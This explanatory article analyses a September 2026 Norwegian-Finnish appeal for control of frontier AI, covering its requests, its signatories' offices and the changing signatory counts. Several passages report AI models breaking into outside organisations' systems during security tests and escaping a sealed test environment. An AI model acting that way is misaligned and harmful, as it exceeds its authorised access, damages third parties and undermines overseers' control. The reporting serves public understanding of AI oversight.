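# Who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, September 2026

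## What is the statement, and what does it ask for?

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (the Call) is a one-page political statement about the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It has no legal force. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published it on September 21, 2026, with 22 signatures, including their own. The signatories want AI companies to test these systems before release and let outsiders examine them. They also want governments to agree on standards and tell each other about serious incidents, and United Nations member states to look into creating an international institution for AI.

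The statement came out on the Monday of the UN high-level week, when heads of state and government speak at the General Assembly in New York each September. The Norwegian news agency NTB reported the launch that afternoon in *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (Digi.no, 2026). Both leaders' offices put the text online, and the Finnish office noted that leaders of other countries could still endorse it. According to the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the aim is to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control.

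*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists three other events from the week of the Call. On Monday, the same day as the Call, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". On Tuesday, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. On Wednesday, the heads of three AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council.

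### The terms

The Call contains no definitions, and four of its terms need one.

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, defines a *frontier AI model* as one of the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time. A model therefore leaves the class when better ones arrive. Sexton accepts the amount of computation used in training as a workable stand-in, but wants definitions to reflect what models can do. The signatories chose neither measure, and a company with a model somewhat behind the best could not tell from the text whether the statement covers that model.

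*Pre-deployment testing* is testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that testing happens then because the developer does not yet know what the model can do. *Independent evaluation* is assessment by somebody other than the developer, although the developer may well hire them.

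A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers some action when a model reaches it. For example, governments might agree to meet as soon as any model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The Call itself does not set any thresholds.

### Risks, incidents and warnings

The statement begins with AI's potential to improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. It then warns that rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". It does not mention human extinction, lost jobs or autonomous weapons, all topics of discussion that September. A leader who doubted the more dramatic forecasts could easily sign a warning worded this way.

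The signatories next write that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without authorization. They name no company, but the cases are easy to identify. In September 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Meta had disclosed a similar case in August (Ortutay, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, Associated Press, 2026). Days before the Call, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). The words about getting round safeguards fit an earlier OpenAI case best. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment,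 whereas Anthropic and Meta blamed test set-ups that had left the internet open by mistake.

After the incidents, the statement cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives" who fear that AI is developing faster than anyone can manage the risks. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), an NTB report from five days before the launch, shows whose warnings Støre had been listening to. Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all warned about where the technology was heading. Støre told NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

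The Call contains no request to slow down, which is a little surprising given those sources. Stubb addressed the point in the press releases. In the Norwegian version, he lists three options, to compete, to cooperate or to slow development, and picks cooperation, as quoted in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) for the broadcaster NRK. In the Finnish version, the third option is to withdraw, which is easier to reject. Støre came closer to the AI workers' appeal when he said that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets humans keep control. Guterres had told reporters on September 16 that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

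The signatories then state their principle: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." They add that its development and use must respect international law, and that stronger oversight must not leave poorer countries further behind. They don't define control. It could mean a person who approves each important action, an off switch, or only a law that holds somebody responsible afterwards, and these would require very different things of a developer. The signatories also don't address the principle to anyone in particular, but they name addressees in the three numbered requests that end the text.

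### The three requests

The first request is that companies develop "transparent safety protocols", including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

"Mandatory" is the firmest word in the Call, but it is unclear who would impose the testing. Most of the signatories lead governments that could propose a law requiring it, yet they direct the request to the companies. Under a literal reading, a company could comply by making tests compulsory in its own rulebook. The Call also has no clause on what should follow a bad result, so a model could fail its test and still go on sale. Støre was stricter on this point in his summary for NTB, saying that companies must be able to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm. "Pre-deployment" is also ambiguous, because if deployment means release to the public,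 a model used only in-house might never have to be tested, and one of the models in Anthropic's four incidents was an internal research model.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives one idea of how much access is enough. METR investigates the four incidents with access to records from well outside the period in which they happened, and to employees whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. These terms are generous, but they depend on Anthropic's consent. If developers were obliged to give access, it would not depend on their goodwill, which is presumably why the signatories included access in their request.

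The same incidents complicate the case for testing. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. Claude broke into those outside systems during tests of roughly the kind that the signatories want to make compulsory. Anthropic had already concluded in July that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. The Call does not say how to isolate tests, and without such guidance, more testing could lead to more accidents of this sort.

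The second request is for governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards", become more transparent, and ensure that countries in all regions can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they trust. The European Union is the obvious example of a regional organisation, and the president of its executive body, the European Commission, is among the signatories. "Further develop" implies that the work is already under way, so a government that has an AI safety programme could say it is complying.

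The concrete request is for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and events in the summer of 2026 support the idea. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI had disclosed its case on July 21. It found three break-ins, and of the three organisations affected, the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it might have taken much longer for anyone to find out. But the request includes no test of what makes an incident serious, no recipient for the reports and no time limit. It also leaves out near misses, which Guterres included when he spoke at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the same summit, participants proposed regional pools of computing power for countries that have too little of their own, which would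 be one way to meet the last part of the request.

The third request is that UN member states "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". This is the most ambitious request but also the most weakly worded, since a state could explore the idea in good faith and decide against it. The institution would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. These powers are modest even taken together. The institution could call a meeting but could not order a company to switch off a model, and enabling verification is less than carrying out inspections.

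The signatories do not list the existing mechanisms. Guterres named two in the Security Council on November 24, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026): the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give all countries the same evidence. As he described them, neither verifies anything, so that part of the institution's work would be new.

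People who retold the third request tended to strengthen it. In the headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders "seek" a UN-backed body, and the word "explore" is missing. Stubb did much the same in his press release, where he encouraged UN members to act so that such international bodies would exist. The fact box in the NRK report, which credits NTB, wrongly states that the institution summons states that cross the limits. In the Call, AI models cross the thresholds, and the states meet to discuss what to do. A body that summons offending states sounds like a court, and governments would be much warier of joining one.

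### What the Call commits anyone to

The statement does not legally bind its signatories to anything. Its operative words are "call for", and the signatories do not promise to do anything themselves. Only the second request is addressed to their own governments by name, and it too is an appeal. The Norwegian and Finnish words for the document, *opprop* and *vetoomus*, both mean "appeal". The text has no deadline, secretariat, budget or means of enforcement. A signatory who ignored all three requests would break no rule, though critics at home could quote the statement against them.

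On NRK's evening news programme, a journalist asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, what a call changes. Micaelsen more or less accepted the doubt behind the question, and answered that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they have when a few companies in a few countries are at the frontier of research. When NTB asked Støre who would take the matter forward, he said he would not settle that yet. He said it might happen within the UN or more regionally, and that the G7 group of large economies was also working on ideas. Guterres welcomed the Call. Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that he urged member states to build on existing mechanisms, which repeats the Call's third request.

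Unlike the Call, a treaty would place obligations under international law on the states that join it, usually after their parliaments approve. Its text would have to define its terms because governments will later argue over who is in breach. Støre drew a comparison with nuclear technology, telling NTB that the world got the non-proliferation treaty and an organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency, with routines and controls that make it safer. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's inspections. For AI, concrete international agreements do not yet exist, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. The Call is a much earlier step, in which leaders say publicly that they might want such an agreement.

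Some campaigners thought that was too little. Aguirre welcomed the week's appeals but asked every country for measures it could enforce at once under its own law: licences that require companies to prove a system is controllable before they build it and again before they release it, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, a halt to the most dangerous lines of development, and a market ban for companies that fall short. A national parliament could pass most of these without waiting for the UN, but it would have been far harder to get 22 leaders to sign such a list within a week.

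The list of signatories grew to about 30 countries by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), and other initiatives that autumn covered some of the same ground. On November 9, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. That pledge is close to the Call's first two requests, but this time companies joined in making it. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. At the summit, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, which added a deadline to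 the idea behind the third request.

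## Who signed on September 21, 2026, and in what office?

The launch list has 22 names. Twenty-one hold national office, and they represent 20 countries because two are from Finland. The other signatory, Ursula von der Leyen, is president of the European Commission. The table lists the names in the order the President of the Republic of Finland published them.

| Name | Office | Country |
|---|---|---|
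| Jonas Gahr Støre | Prime minister | Norway |
| Alexander Stubb | President | Finland |
| Petteri Orpo | Prime minister | Finland |
| Anthony Albanese | Prime minister | Australia |
| Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani | Minister of foreign affairs | Bahrain |
| Mark Carney | Prime minister | Canada |
| Mette Frederiksen | Prime minister | Denmark |
| Kristen Michal | Prime minister | Estonia |
| Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission | None (EU body) |
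| Friedrich Merz | Federal chancellor | Germany |
| Kristrún Frostadóttir | Prime minister | Iceland |
| Micheál Martin | Prime minister | Ireland |
| Kassym-Jomart Tokayev | President | Kazakhstan |
| William Ruto | President | Kenya |
| Edgars Rinkēvičs | President | Latvia |
| Maia Sandu | President | Moldova |
| Rob Jetten | Prime minister | Netherlands |
| Lawrence Wong | Prime minister | Singapore |
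| Pedro Sánchez | Prime minister | Spain |
| Cyril Ramaphosa | President | South Africa |
| Hakan Fidan | Minister of foreign affairs | Türkiye |
| Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Deputy prime minister and minister of foreign affairs | United Arab Emirates |

Norway and Finland come first because they launched the Call. The other names follow the alphabetical order of the countries in English, with the European Commission between Estonia and Germany. Spain comes before South Africa, presumably by mistake. The order below the first three names therefore doesn't reflect the signatories' importance. The Dutch government put the text on its website a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported the same three names at the top.

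### How much power the offices carry

The 22 signatories are 11 prime ministers, German Chancellor Merz, six presidents of countries, three foreign ministers, and European Commission President von der Leyen.

The signatures of the twelve heads of government are the easiest to interpret, because each leads a cabinet that could draft a law on AI testing. In Norway, Australia, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain, the head of state is a monarch who stays out of politics. In Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland and Singapore, the head of state is a president with few powers over policy. Finland is the only one of the twelve countries where the prime minister shares foreign policy with a strong president.

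The six presidents' powers vary much more. Ruto and Ramaphosa each head both the state and the government. Kazakhstan has a prime minister, but Tokayev sets policy. In Latvia and Moldova, the prime minister runs the government and the president mainly represents the country abroad. Rinkēvičs can submit bills to the Latvian parliament, but he doesn't direct any ministry. So the head of government signed for 14 of the 20 countries, or 15 if Tokayev is counted.

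The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make treaties, foreign ministers can act for their state in concluding a treaty, just as heads of state and heads of government can. Other officials normally have to produce "full powers", a document authorising them to do so. The International Court of Justice applies the same rule to states that never joined the convention.

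A foreign minister can even bind a country by speaking. In the classic case, which involved two of the countries on the launch list, Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat in 1919 that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that his statement bound Norway. The Call differs because its signatories, whatever their office, promised nothing, while Ihlen had given a definite answer to a definite request.

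The difference is political and probably real but small. Türkiye abolished the post of prime minister in 2018, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan now heads the government and can dismiss his ministers. He could distance himself from a text that Fidan signed much more easily than from one he had signed himself. Bahrain has a king and a prime minister above Al Zayani. Sheikh Abdullah's signature carries more weight, since he is also deputy prime minister and a brother of his country's president. None of the three runs the ministry that would write rules for AI companies, although a new UN institution would fall within a foreign minister's job.

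Rank is a poor guide to influence among the signatories. Rinkēvičs is a head of state but belongs to no cabinet, while Fidan is a cabinet member in a much larger country. In the press release, the President of Finland calls all 22 signatories "leaders", but Stanciuc's phrase "leaders and ministers" is more exact.

### Why Finland has two names

Finland is the only country with two signatories. Latvia, Moldova and Kazakhstan also have both a president and a prime minister, but only their presidents signed.

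The Finnish constitution offers a good explanation. Under Section 93, the president directs foreign policy "in co-operation with the Government" (translation from the Constitute Project's *Finland 1999 (rev. 2018)*, 1999). The Government, which consists of the prime minister and the other ministers, prepares Finland's positions on EU decisions and decides on the related Finnish measures. The president therefore has the main responsibility for relations with countries outside the EU, and the prime minister is responsible for EU policy.

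This split is fairly recent. Finnish presidents once had much more freedom to act, but the present constitution, in force since 2000, ties the president more closely to ministers who answer to parliament. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's account of the president's duties, EU membership has also helped shift executive power towards the Government. The president still decides on foreign policy initiatives, but must make all significant foreign policy decisions together with the Government, which prepares them.

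The Call covers matters that belong to the president and matters that belong to the Government. A possible UN institution is traditional foreign policy, so Stubb is the natural signatory for that request. Finland would probably pursue common standards and compulsory testing largely through EU legislation, where the Government decides Finland's position and Orpo represents the country at leaders' meetings. Because both men signed, foreign governments can tell that the Call has the Government's support as well as the president's.

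Protocol may also have played a part. Støre launched the Call with Stubb, but his direct counterpart in Helsinki is Orpo, a fellow prime minister. The press release gives no reason for the double signature, and both explanations could be true.

Stubb and Orpo would not necessarily have needed a formal decision. The president makes formal decisions at sessions with the Government, generally held on Fridays with at least five ministers taking part. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Decision making* describes a less formal procedure for lesser steps, which the president can settle in a meeting with the cabinet committee on foreign and security policy or in a talk with the prime minister or the minister concerned. Matters of wide or profound importance may require a discussion with the whole Government. The Call could plausibly have followed the less formal procedure, though proposing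 a new international institution is not a routine step.

Finland's foreign minister and parliament had no visible role. Section 93 makes the foreign minister responsible for communicating important foreign policy positions to other states, so on a strict reading the minister should arguably have been a third Finnish signatory. Parliament has to accept treaties that are significant or that touch on legislation, but the Call is not a treaty.

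### Whom von der Leyen's signature speaks for

Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the launch list: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 19, including France, Italy and Poland, had no signatory of their own, and von der Leyen's signature did not cover them.

The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, but it does not govern the member states, and its president cannot sign a political appeal on behalf of the French president, for example. Whether she can sign for the EU as a whole is less clear. Under the EU treaties, the Commission represents the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy and a few other cases. The Call is partly about product rules, which the Commission handles, and partly about international security, where its role is much more limited.

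In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign an understanding with Switzerland, even though the text was non-binding, because the Council, in which the national governments sit, had not approved the signing. The judgment may not apply to the Call, which is a joint appeal by named leaders rather than an understanding negotiated between two sides. But it is a good reason to take von der Leyen's printed title literally. The Call describes her as president of the European Commission and never mentions the European Union, so the safest reading is that she signed for the Commission alone.

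Her signature was consistent with her own public statements. Five days before the launch, she gave her State of the Union address, the Commission president's annual speech on priorities for the coming year. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* that she called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to bring the leading American AI companies together to discuss the risks. She also told the European Parliament that Europe could get the most value from the technology without developing the most advanced models itself.

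The national leaders discuss such questions in their own body, the European Council. In mid-November they were still debating how to help Europe's AI industry while dealing with the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Seven of the eight member states on the launch list had signed the Call through the person who represents them in the European Council. Latvia is the exception, because its president signed but its prime minister represents it there.

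The eight could not turn the requests into EU law on their own. Most laws need the votes of at least 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population, and these eight have about 38 percent. They could block a law, since four states with more than 35 percent can do that, but blocking is of little use to governments that want new rules.

Despite these limits, von der Leyen may be the signatory with the most direct power over the companies that make frontier models. The Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those that American companies offer in Europe. No prime minister on the list heads an authority with comparable power over these companies. But the act excludes military and national security uses, and the Commission can enforce only what the European Parliament and the member states have agreed.

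### Regions and groups of countries

Thirteen of the 22 signatories come from Europe, not counting Türkiye. They include signatories from every Nordic country except Sweden and every Baltic state except Lithuania. Because the third request is addressed to UN member states, the table sorts the 20 countries by the UN's regional groups. Türkiye takes part in two of these groups, and the table lists it under the one it belongs to for UN elections.

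| UN regional group | Countries on the launch list |
|---|---|
| Western European and Others | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye |
| Asia-Pacific | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Eastern European | Estonia, Latvia, Moldova |
| African | Kenya, South Africa |
| Latin American and Caribbean | None |

The Latin American and Caribbean group was the only regional group with no signatories at the launch, although its 33 members include Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. This is awkward for a text whose second request is that countries "across all regions" should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Two months later, the UN held its summit on AI safety in the same region, in Barbados.

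Africa and the Asia-Pacific are thinly represented. Kenya and South Africa are the only signatories among Africa's 54 states. Two of the four Asia-Pacific countries are Gulf monarchies, and nobody signed from South Asia, China, Japan or Korea. About three quarters of the 20 countries are rich, and Kenya is well behind the rest, so the warning about a widening gap in access to AI comes mostly from the better-off side of that gap. The 20 countries have just under half a billion people, around 6 percent of the world's population, and about a third of those people live in Germany and Türkiye.

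Only two of the seven G7 countries, Canada and Germany, signed Støre's appeal, although he mentioned the G7 as a place where work on AI was going on. The EU also takes part in G7 meetings, and the Commission president is one of its two representatives there.

Five of the 19 countries in the G20, a wider group that includes large emerging economies, signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The EU is also a full member, and Spain attends as a permanent guest. South Africa chaired the group in 2025. Stanciuc noted the day after the launch that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent. All six belong to the G20.

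### AI safety institutes

The signatories' expertise might make up for their small size. An AI safety institute, or AI security institute, is a government body that studies advanced models and tests them for dangerous abilities. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023, and other governments followed. These bodies could supply some of the "qualified evaluators" in the Call's first request.

Ten governments and organisations formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. In December 2025 it dropped the words "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members were then Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of the ten were represented on the launch list, which included the national leaders of Australia,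 Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and von der Leyen, whose Commission includes the EU's AI Office.

These five are at different stages. Canada opened its institute in November 2024, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University the same year. Australia announced an institute only in November 2025, and Kenya joined the network before it had an institute of its own. Unlike the others, the AI Office is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise, and it can demand information that they have to request.

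The network's members have already tested models together. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, they examined whether AI models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which is widely spoken in Kenya. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may well answer it in another language, which a tester who speaks only English would miss. The exercise was modest compared with the institution the signatories have in mind, but it shows what "trusted evaluation" in more than one region could look like.

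Most of the other countries on the list had less to offer. Germany, the largest economy of the 20, and the other seven EU members that signed have no seats of their own in the network and take part only through the AI Office. EU members can have their own seats, as France does, alongside the EU's. Spain has a dedicated AI agency, in A Coruña, but its main task is to supervise compliance with the AI Act.

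The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026) sets out a plan for working with other countries on the risks and benefits of AI. The foreign minister, the minister for trade and development and the minister for the digital economy signed it and sent it to parliament in July 2026, so Jetten had a government policy to refer to when he signed the call two months later.

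Norway, whose prime minister heads the list, was still preparing a new AI safety strategy three weeks after the launch, according to Urke (2026) in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. In November Norway and the United Kingdom, which is not on the list, agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI security, international governance, computing power and defence (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The United Kingdom has the longest-established institute, which makes it a sensible partner for a country that wants compulsory testing but has limited capacity to carry it out.

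### Developers and other sources of leverage

None of the 20 countries has a company that makes the most capable general-purpose models, but several have notable developers. Canada's Cohere builds language models for businesses. In Abu Dhabi, the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models, which anyone can download. Germany's Black Forest Labs specialises in generating images. Singapore and Spain have paid for public models that handle regional languages better than American models do, though Singapore's build on models that foreign companies had already trained.

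These models are advanced in the ordinary sense, but they would hardly count as frontier models under Sexton's definition. All the companies involved in the incidents the Call alludes to are American, so a law requiring domestic developers to test their models, if a signatory introduced one, would not cover the models that prompted the Call. To reach those, a government would have to regulate what foreign companies may sell in its market, as the EU does, or persuade the United States to act.

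Some of the 20 have another kind of leverage, which could give a determined government some influence over the AI industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch government already restricts where ASML may sell them. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres with American partners, including OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all run much of their European business through subsidiaries in Ireland. The Call does not mention chips, data centres or export controls, and its signatories did not offer to use this leverage.

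## Why did reports give 20, 21 or 22 countries, and how did the list change?

When Norway and Finland published the Call on September 21, 2026, leaders of 20 countries had signed it. Most reports of 21 or 22 countries probably came from counting people or signatures instead. But at least four more countries joined within three days, so some of the higher figures from later that week are based on a longer list.

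### The count on the day of the launch

The 22 names on the launch list were von der Leyen and 21 national leaders. Two of those leaders represented Finland, so the list covered 20 countries.

The list has 22 names, consisting of 21 national leaders and the Commission. Two of the leaders are Finns, so the list covers 20 countries. A reporter could get 21 by counting each leader as a separate country or by counting the Commission as a country. Making both mistakes gives 22.

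It makes sense to leave the Commission out of the count because the signatories address their third request to UN member states. All 20 countries are members, while the European Union is an observer without a vote in the General Assembly. Von der Leyen's signature also can't be counted as one from every EU member state, which would bring the total to 39 countries: the EU's 27 members and the 12 signatory countries outside it. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), an article on a Turkish-language news and comment site, warned against that reading.

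The President of the Republic of Finland correctly counted 22 leaders from 20 countries "so far" in the Finnish press release. The phrase "from 20 countries" is accurate even for von der Leyen, who is German, although she didn't sign for Germany. The release lists the participants in one long sentence, with the Commission between Ireland and Germany. A hurried reader who counted Finland and Norway once each could include the Commission as a country and get 21.

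### Reports that used the launch list

The Norwegian news agency NTB gave no total in its report, which went online at Digi.no 13 minutes before the Finnish president's office posted the text. NTB named von der Leyen and seven countries, mentioned "a number of EU countries", and made clear that this was the list so far.

AFP's report, published in The Jakarta Post as *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), refers to leaders of "more than 20 countries". The launch list had exactly 20, so by that list the figure is slightly too high. AFP probably saw 21 or 22 names and rounded. Another country could have signed in the nearly nine hours between the Finnish publication and The Jakarta Post's, but there is no sign that one did.

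Hindustan Times used almost the same words a day later but wrote of over 20 leaders, which is correct with or without von der Leyen.

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published on September 23, gives the signatories as the leaders of more than 20 countries "as well as" the president of the Commission. Because she is counted separately from the countries, she can't explain the "more than". The list may have grown by then, but the article describes the list published at the launch, without France. The "more than 20" is therefore most likely the same rounding as AFP's.

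The figure of 21 comes from two reports on September 22. Stanciuc reported in The Next Web that leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed, together with the Commission. The 21 countries and the Commission add up to 22, the number of names on the launch list, so Stanciuc probably counted Finland twice, even though the article mentions its president and prime minister side by side.

Stanciuc may instead have counted correctly, working from the copy of the Call that the Dutch government posted that day. A 21st country could have signed by then. It could have been Austria, Luxembourg or Romania, which all appear on a list published two days later, but not France, which Stanciuc lists among the absent. A dated copy of the Dutch page would settle the question. Without one, a miscount is the better guess, because it doesn't require a signature that went unreported.

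The other report is The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026). Its headline has 21 countries, but its web address has 22. Publishing systems usually build the address from an early version of the headline, so the writer presumably started with 22 and then lowered it. The site also changed the page three minutes after publishing it, perhaps for this reason. The lower number suggests a recount, since a new signatory would have raised it. The recount seems to have been incomplete, because removing either the Commission or the second Finn from the 22 gives 21, while removing both gives 20. The headline also leaves out North America, although Canada signed.

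The Hague Insider and Stanciuc give the same number, but their agreement is good evidence only if they counted separately. The Hague Insider covers Dutch politics and Stanciuc cites the Dutch government, so both could have taken the figure from the same announcement in The Hague.

The German newspaper Die Welt gave a higher figure, 22. It ran an interview that Stubb had given to Politico, and the article's web address, which Perspektif links, reads in translation "Germany and 21 further countries". If the figure comes from the launch list, Die Welt counted every name as a country, and "Germany and 19 further countries" would have been right. If the article appeared a few days later, 22 might have been a fair count of a longer list.

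Some reports kept using the launch list after it was out of date. On September 28, Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, an NRK article about criticism of the Call, wrote of 22 leaders. The summary at the top of the article mistakenly gives a total of 23, Støre "and 22 other" leaders, although Støre is one of the 22. NRK used the launch list for the names below the text. Austria, which had joined by September 24, is missing from between Australia and Bahrain in the alphabetical part of the list.

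The EU AI Act Newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, reported on October 6 that Finland, Norway and 20 others had signed. That matches the 22 names at the launch if "others" means signatories. As a count of countries, 22 is two too high for the launch list, which has Finland, Norway and 18 others, and too low for the list as it probably stood in October. The newsletter most likely repeated the launch figure two weeks late.

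### The countries that joined that week

Austria, France, Luxembourg and Romania were the first known additions. All four appear in a September 24 article by the Japanese news site GIGAZINE, which counted 22 countries plus the Commission. The match with the 22 names at the launch is a coincidence, so comparing Die Welt's figure with GIGAZINE's would wrongly suggest that no country had joined.

Only France's joining date is known. Perspektif reports that France gave its support on September 23, and other reports are consistent with this. Stanciuc still listed France as absent on the afternoon of September 22, and GIGAZINE included it among the signatories on September 24. Le Monde Informatique called France a non-signatory in a headline on September 23, the day it joined. The article was right about the launch list, and it said France had not signed "for the moment".

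Austria, Luxembourg and Romania joined between the launch and September 24. If the Dutch page did list 21 countries on September 22, one of these three was probably the extra one, and the other two joined later.

France was the most important of the four because it was the third G7 country to sign and chaired the group in 2026. This meant that a supporter of the Call was leading the G7 discussions that Støre had mentioned. The number of G20 countries on the list rose from five to six, as did the number of members of the AI safety institutes' network.

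The four additions raised the number of EU member states that had signed from eight to 12 of 27. Those 12 have about 60 percent of the EU's population, which left them three countries and about five percentage points short of the majority that most EU laws need. Poland and any two other member states that hadn't signed would have closed both gaps. However, a government that supports a one-page appeal may still vote against a detailed law.

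The four added countries are all European, so they did not make the list more geographically balanced. Latin America and the Caribbean still had no known signatory. The four have just under 100 million people combined, about 70 percent of them in France, and brought the list's total population to nearly 600 million, or about 7 percent of the world's.

### Did Denmark and Bahrain leave?

GIGAZINE's list leaves out Denmark and Bahrain, which signed at the launch. Its total is 22 because it includes four countries beyond the original 20 but lacks these two. If Denmark and Bahrain were still signatories on September 24, the correct total that day was 24.

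GIGAZINE most likely left out Bahrain and Denmark by mistake. Only Canada comes between them in the alphabetical list, so someone copying or translating the names could easily have skipped both. It is much less likely that they withdrew. Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, would have had to abandon an initiative of two Nordic neighbours within three days of signing it, and Bahrain would have had to withdraw at about the same time.

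Further weak evidence suggests that Denmark had not withdrawn. On September 28, Eriksen named Frederiksen as one of three prominent signatories in an article about the weakness of the Call. A Danish withdrawal would have strongly supported the article's argument. But the article prints what looks like the launch list, so Eriksen might not have noticed a change.

Perspektif's figure of 26 is more useful because it matches the total for September 24 if Denmark and Bahrain were still on the list: 24 countries, the second Finn and von der Leyen. If they had left, at least two new signatories would have had to join within a day to bring the total back to 26. That could have happened, but an omission by GIGAZINE is a simpler explanation. Only a copy of the official list from September 24 would rule out a withdrawal.

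### Were there 26 countries by September 25?

Perspektif reported the highest figure in September. On September 25 it wrote that the current list on the Norwegian government's website had representatives of 26 countries, plus von der Leyen. The table shows how the possible totals relate, assuming that each new country added one name and that both Finns stayed on the list.

| State of the list | Countries | National leaders | All names |
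|---|---|---|---|
| Launch list | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| GIGAZINE's list | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| GIGAZINE's list with Denmark and Bahrain | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| The same with one more country | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| The same with two more countries | 26 | 27 | 28 |

The number 26 appears in three rows, so Perspektif could have counted all the names on a list of 24 countries, the national leaders on a list of 25, or the countries on a list of 26.

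The row with 24 countries has the advantage of needing no further signatories after September 24, but it doesn't fit Perspektif's wording. Perspektif lists von der Leyen in addition to the 26, so it would have had to count her twice, once as a country and once as herself. That is unlikely, because the same article explains that her signature doesn't cover the member states.

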